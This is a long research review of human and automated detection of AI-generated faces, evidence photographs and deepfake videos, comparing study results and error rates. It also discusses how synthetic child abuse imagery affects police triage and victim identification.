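Super-recognisers are people with exceptional natural skill at recognising faces, and some police forces use them to identify suspects. Gray and colleagues counted people as super-recognisers if they scored at least two standard deviations above average on three or more tests of remembering or matching real faces. They showed participants StyleGAN3 faces mixed with FFHQ photographs, one at a time. Super-recognisers detected 41% of the synthetic faces, compared with 31% for people from a recruitment website and 30% for volunteers with ordinary scores on the face tests.

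The hit rate depends partly on how readily people answer "synthetic", so a rate below 50% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Super-recognisers were close to guessing (their d′ was 0.02) but leaned towards answering "real". The published d′ and c imply that they labelled about 37% of the real faces as synthetic. The people from the recruitment website labelled real faces as synthetic more often than they did synthetic ones, so a face is less likely to be synthetic if one of them says it is.

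*Too good to be true* (Dunn, White and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 super-recognisers and 89 motivated volunteers, who had above-average but not exceptional face skills, on 200 white faces, half of them real and half generated by the older StyleGAN2. The super-recognisers got 57.3% right and the volunteers 50.7% (Dolan, 2026, *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces*). Dunn and colleagues also report that the super-recognisers scored 15 points higher than a typical sample, which must therefore have scored about 42%. The volunteers' lead over the typical sample was about as large as the super-recognisers' lead over the volunteers, so exceptional face recognition may account for only half of the 15 points.

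The groups' scores also overlap considerably. Given the published effect size (0.55 standard deviations), a randomly chosen volunteer would outscore a randomly chosen super-recogniser about 35% of the time. The effect size also implies that individual scores varied by about 12 points, whereas chance over 200 faces would produce variation of only about 3.5 points. Some people are therefore better than others at telling real faces from AI-generated ones, but skill at recognising faces only loosely predicts who they are. In UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), James Dunn suggests that there may be "super-AI-face-detectors" whom face-recognition tests would miss.

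The researchers used neural networks trained to recognise identities to measure how close each face was to the average. Synthetic faces were closer than real ones. Super-recognisers were more likely to call a face synthetic when it was close to the average, but the volunteers did not use this clue. According to Dolan, the volunteers relied on apparent age and often judged older-looking faces to be real. Super-recognisers were also more often right when they felt confident, while the volunteers' confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

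Combining the answers of eight people raised accuracy for super-recognisers but not for volunteers. This is roughly what we would expect from majority voting. If eight people each judge every face correctly 57.3% of the time, independently, and break ties at random, their majority is right about 66% of the time. If each is right 50.7% of the time, the majority is right only about 52% of the time.

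Talent with faces may not help people detect other kinds of fakes. Gray and colleagues cite a study with the Berlin police in which super-recognisers were no better than other viewers at detecting deepfake videos. Ramon, Bobak and White (2019) had already warned in *Super‐recognizers* that there was no evidence that laboratory accuracy carries over directly to police or security work, even with real faces.

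### Training on visible flaws

Gray and colleagues also tested a training session of about five minutes. Participants saw six synthetic faces with the flaws pointed out, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth or an odd hairline. They then practised with feedback and looked at the flawed examples again. The study compared them with a separate group of untrained participants.

Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, tested the same people twice. Their 184 volunteers judged 16 faces, then 95 received training while the other 89 took a coffee break, and everyone judged 16 more. The training taught people to inspect a face region by region, starting with the ears and eyes, and listed warning signs such as very smooth skin, asymmetry and glasses that blend into the face. The table compares untrained with trained judgments. The false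 alarm rates for Gray and colleagues, and d′ and c for Rehman and colleagues, are calculated from their published averages.

| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gray, super-recognisers | 41% to 64% | about 37% to 36% | 0.02 to 0.74 | 0.32 to −0.02 |
| Gray, ordinary viewers | 31% to 51% | about 46% to 51% | −0.49 to −0.07 | 0.34 to 0.00 |
| Rehman, trained group | 57% to 79% | 22% to 37% | 0.94 to 1.15 | 0.30 to −0.24 |

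Every group's detection rate for synthetic faces rose by at least 20 percentage points, but for different reasons. Super-recognisers became more sensitive and stopped leaning towards answering "real", so they caught more fakes without raising more false alarms. Rehman and colleagues' trainees mostly became more suspicious. Their accuracy rose by 3.7 points, and they finished 2.8 points ahead of the coffee-break group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

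That training made trainees' verdicts less useful for some purposes. The likelihood ratio of a "synthetic" verdict fell from about 2.6 to 2.1, so it became weaker evidence that an image was synthetic. "Real" verdicts became more trustworthy, which would suit someone who wants to let through as few fakes as possible, but not police officers who might dismiss photographs of real victims.

Without training, the judgments of ordinary viewers in Gray and colleagues' study were misleading. After training, viewers flagged about half of the synthetic faces and half of the real ones as synthetic, so their judgments were no better than guessing. They also took 3.0 seconds over each face instead of 1.6.

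When Gray and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of faces, training raised super-recognisers' accuracy from 54% to 64% and ordinary viewers' from 42% to 48%. The gains in d′ were about half as large as with single faces. Some of the difference may come from comparing different participants, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the larger gains.

Such training often makes people more suspicious of real images. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen, Seo and colleagues in which training raised accuracy on GAN portraits by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real faces by 5. One cause may be that real photographs also contain odd hair, smooth skin and lopsided earrings. Bad advice may also contribute. Rehman and colleagues told people that asymmetry might be a sign of a synthetic face, but StyleGAN faces tend to be more symmetrical than real ones.

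### Training on six qualities of the whole face

Viewers often misread such clues, as Miller and colleagues found, and a group at the Australian National University built a training method to correct this. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, had 45 people rate faces on six qualities:

- distinctiveness
- memorability
- proportionality
- symmetry
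- attractiveness
- expressiveness

Participants rated about 100 faces and learned which were synthetic. Nobody told them that synthetic faces tend to be more symmetrical, proportional and attractive but less distinctive, memorable and expressive, so they had to work that out from the examples. The tests before and after training used faces that weren't in the training set.

*People can learn to spot AI faces* reports a test in which participants tried to pick the one synthetic face out of three. After training, their accuracy rose from 40% to 80%, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. Everyone improved, and several people came close to 100%. Participants' confidence matched their accuracy only after the training. The researchers ruled out practice as the explanation by having a control group take the test twice without training.

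As with pairs, a general tendency to answer "synthetic" can't raise scores on this test, so the gain must be in sensitivity. Under the usual signal detection model, a score of 40% corresponds to a d′ of about 0.2 and 80% to about 1.7. That increase is roughly four times what Gray and colleagues' super-recognisers gained on pairs, although both studies used StyleGAN3.

Several differences could explain the gap. The Australian training took up to an hour instead of five minutes and used far more examples. It also taught qualities that nearly every StyleGAN3 face shares, while Gray and colleagues taught flaws that only some faces have.

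A Canadian team at the University of Victoria replicated the result, and the training also worked online. The team's leader, Jim Tanaka, says in MacLaurin's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud* that accuracy rose by nearly 30 per cent in less than an hour. That is a smaller gain than the Australian rise from 40% to 80%, whether he means percentage points or a relative increase, but the two figures may come from different tests.

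The study's main weakness is that it used StyleGAN3, a generator published in 2021, about five years before the study appeared. Participants may have learned how StyleGAN3 faces differ from Flickr portraits, and faces from other generators may not differ from photographs in the same way.

### Intelligence analysts and forensic experience

The trial with US intelligence analysts used more varied pictures, with synthetic images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Each of the 32 analysts judged about 40 images, attended a 30-minute online talk on the typical flaws of AI images, and then judged about 40 more. Together they made 2,544 judgments. The talk included real photographs with compression and focus problems, to teach analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is synthetic.

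Kamali and colleagues report that training raised accuracy by 9 points from 72%, mostly because analysts wrongly rejected fewer real photographs. From their own figures, however, the gain appears to be smaller and to have a different source. In their analysis, accuracy rose by 14 points on real images and by a statistically insignificant 4 points on synthetic ones. Such an improvement on real images would be unusual and welcome, since other training tends to make people reject more of them.

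The researchers split the images into two sets. One group of analysts judged set A before the talk and set B after it, and the other group did the reverse. The regression estimates give these accuracies:

| | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

Comparing the same images with and without training gives gains of 6 and 5 points. The published figure of 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements. The group that moved from set B to set A improved by 10 points, and the group that moved from set A to set B improved by 1. Both groups had the training, so the 9-point difference reflects set A being easier.

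In the same comparison, analysts gained about 8 points on synthetic images and 3 on real ones, so they improved mainly by catching more fakes, without rejecting more real photographs. The trial's signal detection results are consistent with this: sensitivity rose, and the criterion moved slightly towards answering "synthetic". The published 40-point gain on portraits has the same problem, and probably means that one set had much easier portraits than the other.

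A gain of 5 or 6 points from half an hour's teaching is still useful. The trial had no group that skipped the talk, so practice could account for part of the gain, but Rehman and colleagues' coffee-break group improved by only 0.2 points. Training makes a single verdict only slightly more reliable. If 1% of images are synthetic, a "synthetic" verdict from one of these analysts would be right about 2.1% of the time before training and 2.6% after.

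Before training in the trial, analysts with no background in digital forensics scored 63%, those with less than a year of experience 75%, and those with more than a year 74%. Some experience went with better scores, but scores were no higher among analysts with more than a year of it. After training, the three groups' scores rose by 9, 5 and 2 points respectively, which brought them closer together. Each group had only about ten people, and analysts who choose forensic work may already have been better at telling real images from synthetic ones.

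As a group, the analysts were no better than the public. They scored about 70% before training, while visitors to the researchers' website had scored about 75% on the larger collection the images came from.

No published experiment appears to have tested working forensic image examiners on photorealistic synthetic stills. The closest evidence comes from the ten or so analysts with more than a year's experience, who judged by eye. An examiner would also have software and the image file, so a test of unaided judgment might underestimate a forensic laboratory's accuracy.

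### How long the training lasts, and whether it carries over

Most of these experiments tested people straight after the training. The exception is *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces*, which describes four experiments with 661 people on a programme called DISCERN-AI. According to the University of Southampton, participants guess whether each face is real and then get feedback. Each block of practice focuses on one feature, the university says, and some features are useful clues while others only seem to be, so people also learn what to ignore.

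Without the training programme, participants judged StyleGAN2 faces worse than chance. After it, they did better than chance, and in two of the experiments they still did so 20 days later, despite having taken a shortened version. This is encouraging, but better than chance is a low standard, and reviewers need the skill for longer than 20 days.

The skill looks harder to apply to newer generators. Training on visible flaws can work only while those flaws exist, and Macdonald notes that a software update or a different prompt can remove them. Research on face morphing, which blends two people's photographs into one so that both can use the same passport, has shown a similar problem. Gray and colleagues cite one experiment in which training helped people spot morphs with blurred hair and jawlines. In another, researchers removed those flaws and taught subtler signs such as smooth skin, and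 training made no difference.

Dawel and colleagues expect the six qualities to be more durable, because generators learn what faces have in common and so tend to produce typical ones. But Ivory and Nightingale found that more average faces were no easier to classify in a collection that included both StyleGAN2 and newer Firefly faces. Users of current generators can also get less typical faces by asking for a crooked nose, or by uploading a photograph of a distinctive face and asking for one like it. A clue that helps with one generator can also mislead with another. Smooth skin was the only feature associated with higher accuracy on Firefly faces in Ivory and colleagues' experiment, but DISCERN-AI teaches people to disregard it as a false clue in StyleGAN2 faces.

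The analysts' trial doesn't settle the matter, because the talk and the test used images from the same three generators, all from 2024. By Das's figures, people identify images from recent models much less often than early Midjourney ones, so the same talk might help less today. A direct test would be to train people on StyleGAN3 faces and then show them portraits from ChatGPT or Gemini, mixed with photographs that don't come from Flickr.

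Dawel and colleagues think they could adapt their method to each new model by replacing the training pictures. This would take only about a hundred labelled faces and an hour of each person's time, but they have no evidence yet that it would work.

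## Automated detectors, alone and on the same images as people

Detectors are programs trained to classify images as real or synthetic. Like Dawel and colleagues' trainees, they learn from labelled examples, but from thousands or millions of images instead of about a hundred. As with human trainees, what they learn from one generator may not apply to the next.

### How a detector learns and why it goes out of date

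Developers train a detector on real and synthetic images. The detector is a neural network that gives each image a score between 0 and 1, and training adjusts it so that synthetic images score closer to 1 and real ones closer to 0. The finished detector labels an image synthetic if its score passes a cut-off, usually 0.5.

Nobody tells the network what to look for, so it learns whatever separates the real training images from the synthetic ones. That may be a faint regularity among neighbouring pixels, left by the way a generator enlarges a small picture, or an accident of collection, such as all the real images coming from one photo site. Either pattern can be missing from images from other sources.

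Detectors that perform almost equally well on images like their training data can differ more on images from other generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of turning a general image network into a detector. It measured AUC, the percentage chance that a random synthetic image gets a higher score than a random real one. On new images from the collection that supplied the training data, all four versions had an AUC between 99.4 and 99.9. On other generators they ranged from 95.0 to 99.7, and one of the three versions that had tied for first on the familiar images came last.

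Real photographs change too. *SSAFE* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual collections of real images are old and don't resemble pictures from recent phones, so a detector may mistake a sharp modern photograph for a synthetic image. The paper's solution was to use varied training images. It trained only a very simple classifier, using the output of a large existing network that was built for other purposes and left unchanged. The classifier got 89.4% right on a benchmark called AIGIBench when trained on 10,000 images, with the synthetic ones drawn from eight dissimilar generators, and 88.5% when trained on the benchmark's own 288,000 images.

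### Detectors on recent generators

In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 126,600 synthetic images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026 and matched them with as many real ones. They tested 15 detectors as their developers had published them, and none classified more than 55.4% of the images correctly. They then retrained the detectors on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest and on DailyBench, another recent collection. The table gives the percentages of real and synthetic images that three detectors classified correctly. MAFDNet is Ding and colleagues' own design.

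| Detector | As published (real / synthetic) | Retrained, same collection | Retrained, DailyBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIDE | 99.3% / 0.1% | 86.1% / 88.2% | 20.7% / 83.9% |
| LTD | 96.3% / 3.7% | 76.4% / 97.8% | 9.9% / 94.0% |
| MAFDNet | (new) | 89.7% / 87.3% | 74.3% / 65.3% |

The published version of AIDE labelled almost every image real. A different cut-off would not have fixed this, because its scores for real and synthetic images overlapped almost completely. Retraining the same design raised its accuracy to 87%, so the old training images were the problem. But on DailyBench, the retrained AIDE labelled four in five real images as synthetic, and 12 of the 17 retrained detectors did the same to more than half of the real images.

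MAFDNet held up best, but its verdicts were much less informative outside the collection it had trained on. A verdict of "synthetic" multiplied the odds that an image was synthetic by about 8.5 on that collection, by 2.5 on DailyBench and by 1.8 on a third collection, Treasure-37. The Treasure-37 figure is about the same as for Tan and colleagues' lay participants.

### Fakes that have circulated as news

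Images straight from a generator are easy to collect and label. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, looked instead for fakes that had spread online in connection with public events. They kept 600 images that AI had wholly or partly made, each with evidence such as the creator's admission or the original photograph, and added 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They then ran 24 detectors on them:

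| Kind of detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten conventional detectors (average) | 27.6% | 11.6% | 58.0% |
| Six vision-language models trained for forensic work (average) | 38.7% | 17.8% | 60.4% |
| Eight general-purpose vision-language models (average) | 51.9% | 5.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best general-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |

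Of the 600 synthetic images, 222 (37%) were classified as real by at least three quarters of the 24 detectors. All ten conventional detectors scored between 5 and 36 points lower than their averages across eight earlier benchmarks. The detector with the highest earlier average fell from 95.0% to 60.6%. It used a smaller version of the general network that Lee and colleagues favour, but Yu and colleagues had retrained the network itself, not just a classifier on top of it.

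Small edits were especially hard to detect. The collection includes 20 edited pictures whose originals are known, and for 17 of them most detectors accepted both versions as real. In one case, somebody used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors accepted the original and rejected the edit.

The general-purpose models did better partly because they can use facts about the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3 flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation cited the sign's survival of the wildfire. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classified the same picture as real, citing its plausible lighting and terrain. Yu and colleagues tested the detectors on 126 of the images both with the whole post and with only the picture. With the whole post, general-purpose models caught 12.8 percentage points more, while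 conventional detectors did 5 points worse. These images, or articles debunking them, may also have been in some models' training data. The general-purpose models' scores therefore reflect fact-checking as well as vision, and may overstate how well they would do on a picture that nobody has written about.

### Why some papers report much better results

Giakoumoglou and colleagues report an average AUC of 97.4 for their own detector, FOX, on 14 generators absent from its training. They give no false alarm rate, hit rate or cut-off for this test, so the result shows how well FOX ranks synthetic images above real ones but not how often it classifies images correctly.

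Signal detection theory gives a rough estimate of a detector's catch rate from its AUC. An AUC of 97.4 corresponds to a d′ of about 2.75. With a cut-off that flags only 1% of real images, a detector with that sensitivity would catch about 66% of synthetic ones. For Adobe Firefly images, on which FOX had its lowest AUC (90.0), the figure would be about 30%. These estimates assume that scores for real and synthetic images follow bell curves of equal width, which may not hold for software.

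Both papers include tests of the detector B-Free, which helps explain the gap. Giakoumoglou and colleagues measured its average AUC at 93.3. Yu and colleagues found that it flagged 3.1% of real photographs and caught 36% of the synthetic images. On the same bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUC of 93.3 and that false alarm rate should catch about 60%. So more than half of the apparent fall from 93 to 36 comes from using a different measure, and the rest comes from harder images or the limits of that assumption.

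The papers with strong results also differ on which kind of network makes the best detector. Lee and colleagues found that networks trained on both pictures and text separate real from synthetic images best. Giakoumoglou and colleagues got their best results from DINOv3, which was trained on pictures alone, and weaker results from picture-and-text networks. Each team used its own training and test images, which may explain why different networks did best.

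### Evidence photographs

Unlike these benchmarks, Tan and colleagues' study tested people and models on the same set of images. Its photographs of dented cars and spoiled food also came from the kind of private dispute that no fact-checker has covered. Four vision-language models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B) judged all 200 real photographs and 1,200 synthetic versions, while each of the 136 lay participants judged ten real and ten synthetic images.

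In 800 judgments of real photographs, the models never made a mistake, whereas people rejected 35.8% of them. (Each model saw only 200 real photographs, so its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 1.5%.) But people caught more of the synthetic images:

| Generator | Caught by people | Caught by the models, on average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
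| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

People could tell the hardest generator's images from real photographs, but only very weakly (d′ of about 0.3). They called 48.5% of the generated images synthetic, which Tan and colleagues describe as indistinguishable from chance, but they called only 35.8% of the real photographs synthetic. Gemini 3 Pro caught only 7% of the images from its own company's generator.

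The researchers also ran three older specialist detectors. One caught none of the 1,200 synthetic images, another caught 1.2% and the third 9.2%. These results agree with what Ding and colleagues found for detectors in their published form.

A stricter or looser cut-off could change the models' results, but only if their confidence ratings were informative. When verdicts and ratings were combined into one "looks synthetic" score, Gemini 3 Flash ranked a synthetic image above a real one 81% of the time, compared with 69% for people. Its verdicts alone would give 79%, so the ratings added little. GPT-5.1 gained the most from its ratings, rising from 66% to 75%, while Qwen's ratings made its ranking worse.

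**Receipts.** People wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts, their worst result for any category of real photograph. They missed only 29.1% of synthetic receipts, so they were suspicious of receipts in general. Those who rejected a real receipt often mentioned creases, warped paper or uneven text, all of which are normal on thermal paper. Nearly all participants commented in Chinese, so if many of the receipts were foreign, unfamiliar layouts may have added to the suspicion. Gemini 3 Flash did best on receipts, classifying 90% correctly, which implies that it caught about 88% of the synthetic ones.

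People were right 72.0% of the time in the fastest fifth of their answers, which took about 12 seconds, and 60.6% in the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes. A slow answer could therefore be a sign that an image should be checked another way, since looking longer evidently doesn't settle the question. People also didn't improve during the session, in which they got no feedback. They got 63.2% of the first five images right and 64.2% of the last five.

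GPT-5.1 gave a stock reason, such as the absence of visible AI flaws, for 96% of its "real" verdicts. People gave such reasons 14% of the time and often drew on everyday experience. One synthetic image showed burnt toast on a plate with fresh diced tomatoes. A participant judged it synthetic because nobody would serve the two together, but all four models rated it real with high confidence.

### Portraits

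Software has done much better on faces. In *Is this real?*, the University of Florida study, 2,203 students each rated 200 faces, half of them generated by StyleGAN2. The students were right 49% of the time, correctly identifying 67% of the real faces and 31% of the synthetic ones. A detector got 97% of each kind right.

That detector, a network by Wang and colleagues, appears to be CNNDetect, one of the three that failed on Tan and colleagues' photographs. It caught 1.2% of the synthetic images there. The Florida faces came from StyleGAN2, which is in the same family as the generator behind CNNDetect's training images, so they resembled the images it was trained on. The 97% is therefore weak evidence of how well software does on current generators.

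A comparison by Kim and colleagues from August 2026 used newer portraits, made with ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. It gave 19 vision-language models the same task as the adults in Kim and Kim's experiment, including the four labelled practice pictures. The best of the 14 models tested in June reached 87.1% balanced accuracy, similar to adults in their twenties (88.5%) and thirties (87.7%). About four weeks later, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 92.8%. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.6% with the same practice pictures, but averaged 91.9% when Kim and colleagues repeated the test with five other sets.

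The paper's title says the models have not overtaken people's "calibration", by which it mainly means the criterion, or how readily they answer "synthetic". People of every age had a criterion close to zero. The models ranged from −1.10 for Claude Opus 4.8, which answered "AI" for 87% of all images, to +1.45 for Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted as real 98.5% of the real photographs but also about 82% of the synthetic ones. The July leaders were well calibrated in the usual sense, that their confidence matched their accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy.

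How readily a detector calls an image synthetic strongly affects how much that verdict should count as evidence. Because Claude Fable 5 flagged 22.7% of the real portraits, its "synthetic" verdict multiplied the odds that a portrait was synthetic by only 4.4, compared with 5.9 for the ordinary adults' verdict. The factor for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 58, but that figure rests on a single mistake among 66 real photographs, and the true factor could be as low as 11.

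The verdicts were also unstable. Across six runs with different practice pictures, on average about one image in four got a different answer at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 84.5% in one run. Part of the instability was random, since repeating the same request also changed some answers.

Models that do well on these portraits do worse on other images. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 87% of the synthetic portraits but only 41% of Yu and colleagues' circulating fakes, with nearly the same false alarm rate. Qwen3-VL-235B had 87.1% balanced accuracy on the portraits and 66.2% on Tan and colleagues' evidence photographs. The portraits share a style and the models saw labelled examples, both of which would have helped. The portraits and their labels have also been online since August 2025, so some models may have been trained on them.

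### Video, where people did better

The Florida team also showed 1,901 students 70 ten-second clips of people talking, half of them deepfakes. The students got 63% right, and the better of two detectors got 49%. That detector caught 83% of the deepfakes but also flagged 86% of the genuine clips. Brian Cahill, a psychologist on the team, says in the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* that videos contain more cues for the human brain.

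That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The fake faces came from StyleGAN2, with visibly flawed ones removed by the researchers, while the clips used face swaps and other manipulations from an older collection. The researchers also deliberately chose video detectors that had not been trained on that collection. In Cooke and colleagues' survey, the same people judged several media, and their accuracy was about the same on images and silent video, so motion alone helped little there.

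*Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, by Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), reports a larger test. They built 95 detectors by training 32 designs separately on each of three datasets, leaving out one combination that didn't work. They recruited 200 people, 100 for each of two sets of 1,000 videos. One set, a standard benchmark, contained YouTube clips with clear frontal faces. For the other, volunteers filmed themselves at home doing ordinary things such as drinking from a cup, and the researchers made face-swapped versions with publicly available tools.

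People got 74.3% right on the benchmark and 78.4% on the phone-style footage, while the 95 detectors averaged 61.0% and 53.7%. Comparing people with the average detector is of limited use, because anyone choosing a detector would pick a better one if it were available. On the benchmark the detectors' scores varied widely, and some may have matched people. On the phone-style footage their scores varied so little that even a detector two standard deviations above the average would have been right only about 62% of the time, still well below people's accuracy.

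People's confidence also matched their accuracy more closely than the detectors' did. On phone footage, people's average confidence was 90% when they were right and 77% when they were wrong, compared with 82% and 80% for the detectors.

### Are the errors independent?

Combining judges works best when they make different mistakes, so Tan and colleagues measured how strongly the judges' correctness was correlated across images. A correlation of 1 means that two judges were right and wrong on exactly the same images, and 0 means no relationship. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.84 between any two of the four models, and 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a single model.

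All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic images. Four independent models that each caught 44% would all miss about 10%. The 10% figure assumes all images are equally hard to detect. If each model keeps its actual hit rate for each generator and the errors are otherwise independent, all four would still miss about 29%. Most of the overlap therefore arises because all four models do poorly on images from the same generators. A fifth model of the same kind would catch few additional images from Gemini 3 Pro Image.

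People's judgments are less independent of the models' than the low correlations suggest. The comparison covered 999 images, and the synthetic ones had fewer than two human judgments each on average, so chance largely determines whether "people" got an image right, which pulls any correlation towards zero. People and models also ranked the generators almost identically. The clearest difference is that people often judged real photographs to be synthetic, and the models never did.

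People were right and most of the models were wrong on 18.8% of the images, and the reverse was true on 10.4%. Both groups were wrong on 15.2%. Tan and colleagues conclude that no method based on looking at the picture can authenticate these images, which goes too far because other viewers or software might do better. But an organisation relying on these people and models would have had no warning that those images were a problem.

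### When pooling helps and when it fails

Even if a person and a detector never misjudged the same image, someone would still have to decide which answer to accept when they disagreed. The table shows the results of two simple rules for doing this, applied to one lay participant and Gemini 3 Flash, the best model Tan and colleagues tested. The last two rows are estimates that assume people do equally well, for any one generator, on the images the model catches and the ones it misses.

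| Rule | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lay person alone | 65% | 36% | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 58% | 0% | 79% |
| Flag if either says "synthetic" | about 80% | 36% | about 72% |
| Flag only if both do | about 43% | 0% | about 72% |

Neither rule does better than the model alone. Flagging an image if either the model or the lay person does catches many more fakes, but it also includes all of the lay person's false alarms. That might suit an insurer who wants a long list of claims to examine, but not a police unit looking for real children.

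A better approach is to weight each verdict by its error rates. Since the model almost never flagged a real photograph, its "synthetic" verdict is strong evidence, and a lay person's disagreement should only roughly halve the odds that the image is synthetic. A "real" verdict is much weaker evidence, especially for images from the newest generators, so a second opinion is more useful there, though an untrained viewer is a poor source for one.

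Yu and colleagues tried the either-one rule on pairs of detectors of different kinds. Adding a conventional detector to a general-purpose model improved on the model alone in 35 of 80 pairs. The successful pairs had few false alarms in total. B-Free caught 79 (33%) of the 240 synthetic images that Gemini 3.8 Flash missed and 39% of those that Gemini caught, so the two detectors' results were nearly independent. Together they would catch 73% of synthetic images and flag at most 4.7% of real photographs, which gives a balanced accuracy of at least 84%, compared with 79% for Gemini alone.

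Postiglione and colleagues' videos show how much depends on each group being good at the task. They pooled the ratings for each video, giving more weight to judges who had been more accurate on the others, and then averaged the people's result with the software's:

| | Benchmark videos | Phone-style videos |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One person, on average | 74.3% | 78.4% |
| People pooled | 89.0% | 92.8% |
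| Detectors pooled | 86.9% | 60.7% |
| People and detectors pooled | 94.1% | 92.4% |

About six people judged each video. If six people are each right 78.4% of the time, make independent errors and break ties at random, their majority is right 92.9% of the time, almost exactly the measured figure. The same calculation gives 88.9% for the benchmark videos. People's mistakes on these videos were therefore close to independent, although the weighting may have hidden some shared errors. In Tan and colleagues' study, by contrast, people shared a tendency to suspect that real receipts were fake.

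The detectors' mistakes were far from independent. If 95 detectors were each right 53.7% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 76% of the time, but the pool reached only 60.7%. They were trained on the same three collections, none of which resembled home video. Adding the detectors' judgments to people's therefore raised accuracy by five points on the benchmark but did not raise it on the phone footage.

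Adding the software removed the worst errors, in which the pooled rating was both wrong and confident. People alone made 19 of these on the benchmark videos and 8 on the phone videos, while people and software together made none. Postiglione and colleagues also note that no video badly misled both people and software, and infer that the two err independently. But the pooled software made only one such error on the benchmark videos and seven on the phone videos. That is too few to show independence, because even partly dependent errors could easily have failed to coincide.

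The software doesn't always make the same kind of error either. Tan and colleagues' models classified fakes as real, the Florida video detector classified genuine clips as fake, and Ding and colleagues' detectors switched from one error to the other after retraining. An organisation that wants people and software to catch each other's errors has to test both on its own kind of images, score real and synthetic images separately, and repeat the test when generators change.

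In all of these studies, people judged the images alone, and the researchers combined the answers afterwards. Someone who sees a detector's verdict first may just agree with it, and their agreement then adds no new evidence.

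## Finding real victims among synthetic abuse images

Police search abuse imagery for children they can protect. Judging whether an image is real or synthetic can help them decide where to look first. But a wrong judgment may end the search for a child, and even a correct one can mislead them.

### From a report to a search

US law requires online companies that become aware of suspected child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which the non-profit National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) set up in 1998. The tipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, with 61.8 million images, videos and other files attached, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*. Members of the public sent only about 170,000 of the reports. In the UK, analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess suspected material and work to get criminal images taken down.

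NCMEC's software then compares the files with those already on record, using hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Some kinds of hash also match slightly altered copies. Old material circulates for years, and images of one child have appeared in reports more than 1.4 million times over two decades. Only 48% of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Staff review new files and label them with details such as the child's estimated age range, so that the software can detect later copies and analysts can concentrate on newer material.

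A newly generated image has no earlier copies, so it can't match a known file. Analysts have to examine it along with the other new files, some of which may show a child who is still in danger. Synthetic images can therefore take up a larger share of analysts' time than their share of all files.

NCMEC then sorts reports by urgency. In 2025 it passed on more than 53,000 reports, about one in 400, as urgent or involving a child in imminent danger. Staff found these through companies' own warnings, internal alerts, and reading chats as well as viewing files, so the images are only part of the evidence. NCMEC refers a report to a police force when the company has supplied enough to act on, usually user details, the imagery and a possible location for the child or the offender. More than 10% of company reports in 2025 didn't contain enough information to show where the offence had happened.

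The police then try to identify and locate the child. Account details may lead them to the person who uploaded a file, and a face in a picture may match one in another collection. In one operation with UK authorities, the US Department of Homeland Security ran facial recognition on 4.3 million images and videos, including files from Interpol's Child Sexual Exploitation database. It identified hundreds of children and abusers from crimes that were years old, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, which summarised a Forbes report.

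### Why "real or synthetic" is not quite the question

An investigator needs to know whether a real child has come to harm and whether anyone can reach that child. A detector's verdict answers something slightly different:

| What the file is | Correct verdict | Is there a real victim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picture of a wholly invented child | Synthetic | Nobody in the picture to rescue |
| Photograph of a real child, altered with AI | Synthetic | Yes, perhaps not yet identified |
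| New picture in the likeness of a known victim | Synthetic | Yes, perhaps already identified |
| Genuine photograph that somebody passes off as AI-made | Real | Yes |

The second row matters most when searching for victims. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports more than 275 identified victims of AI-made abuse material in 2024 and 2025, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them. ABC News' 2024 report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images are spreading* mentions a US soldier in Alaska whom prosecutors accused of using an AI chatbot to sexualise innocent pictures of children he knew. If an investigator closed such a case because a detector had correctly labelled the images synthetic, those children would remain within the suspect's reach.

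According to IWF's *AI becoming 'child sexual abuse machine'* (2026), AI videos of abuse often include likenesses of real, recognisable victims. If the police have already identified the child, such a video may not call for a new search, but its circulation harms that person again.

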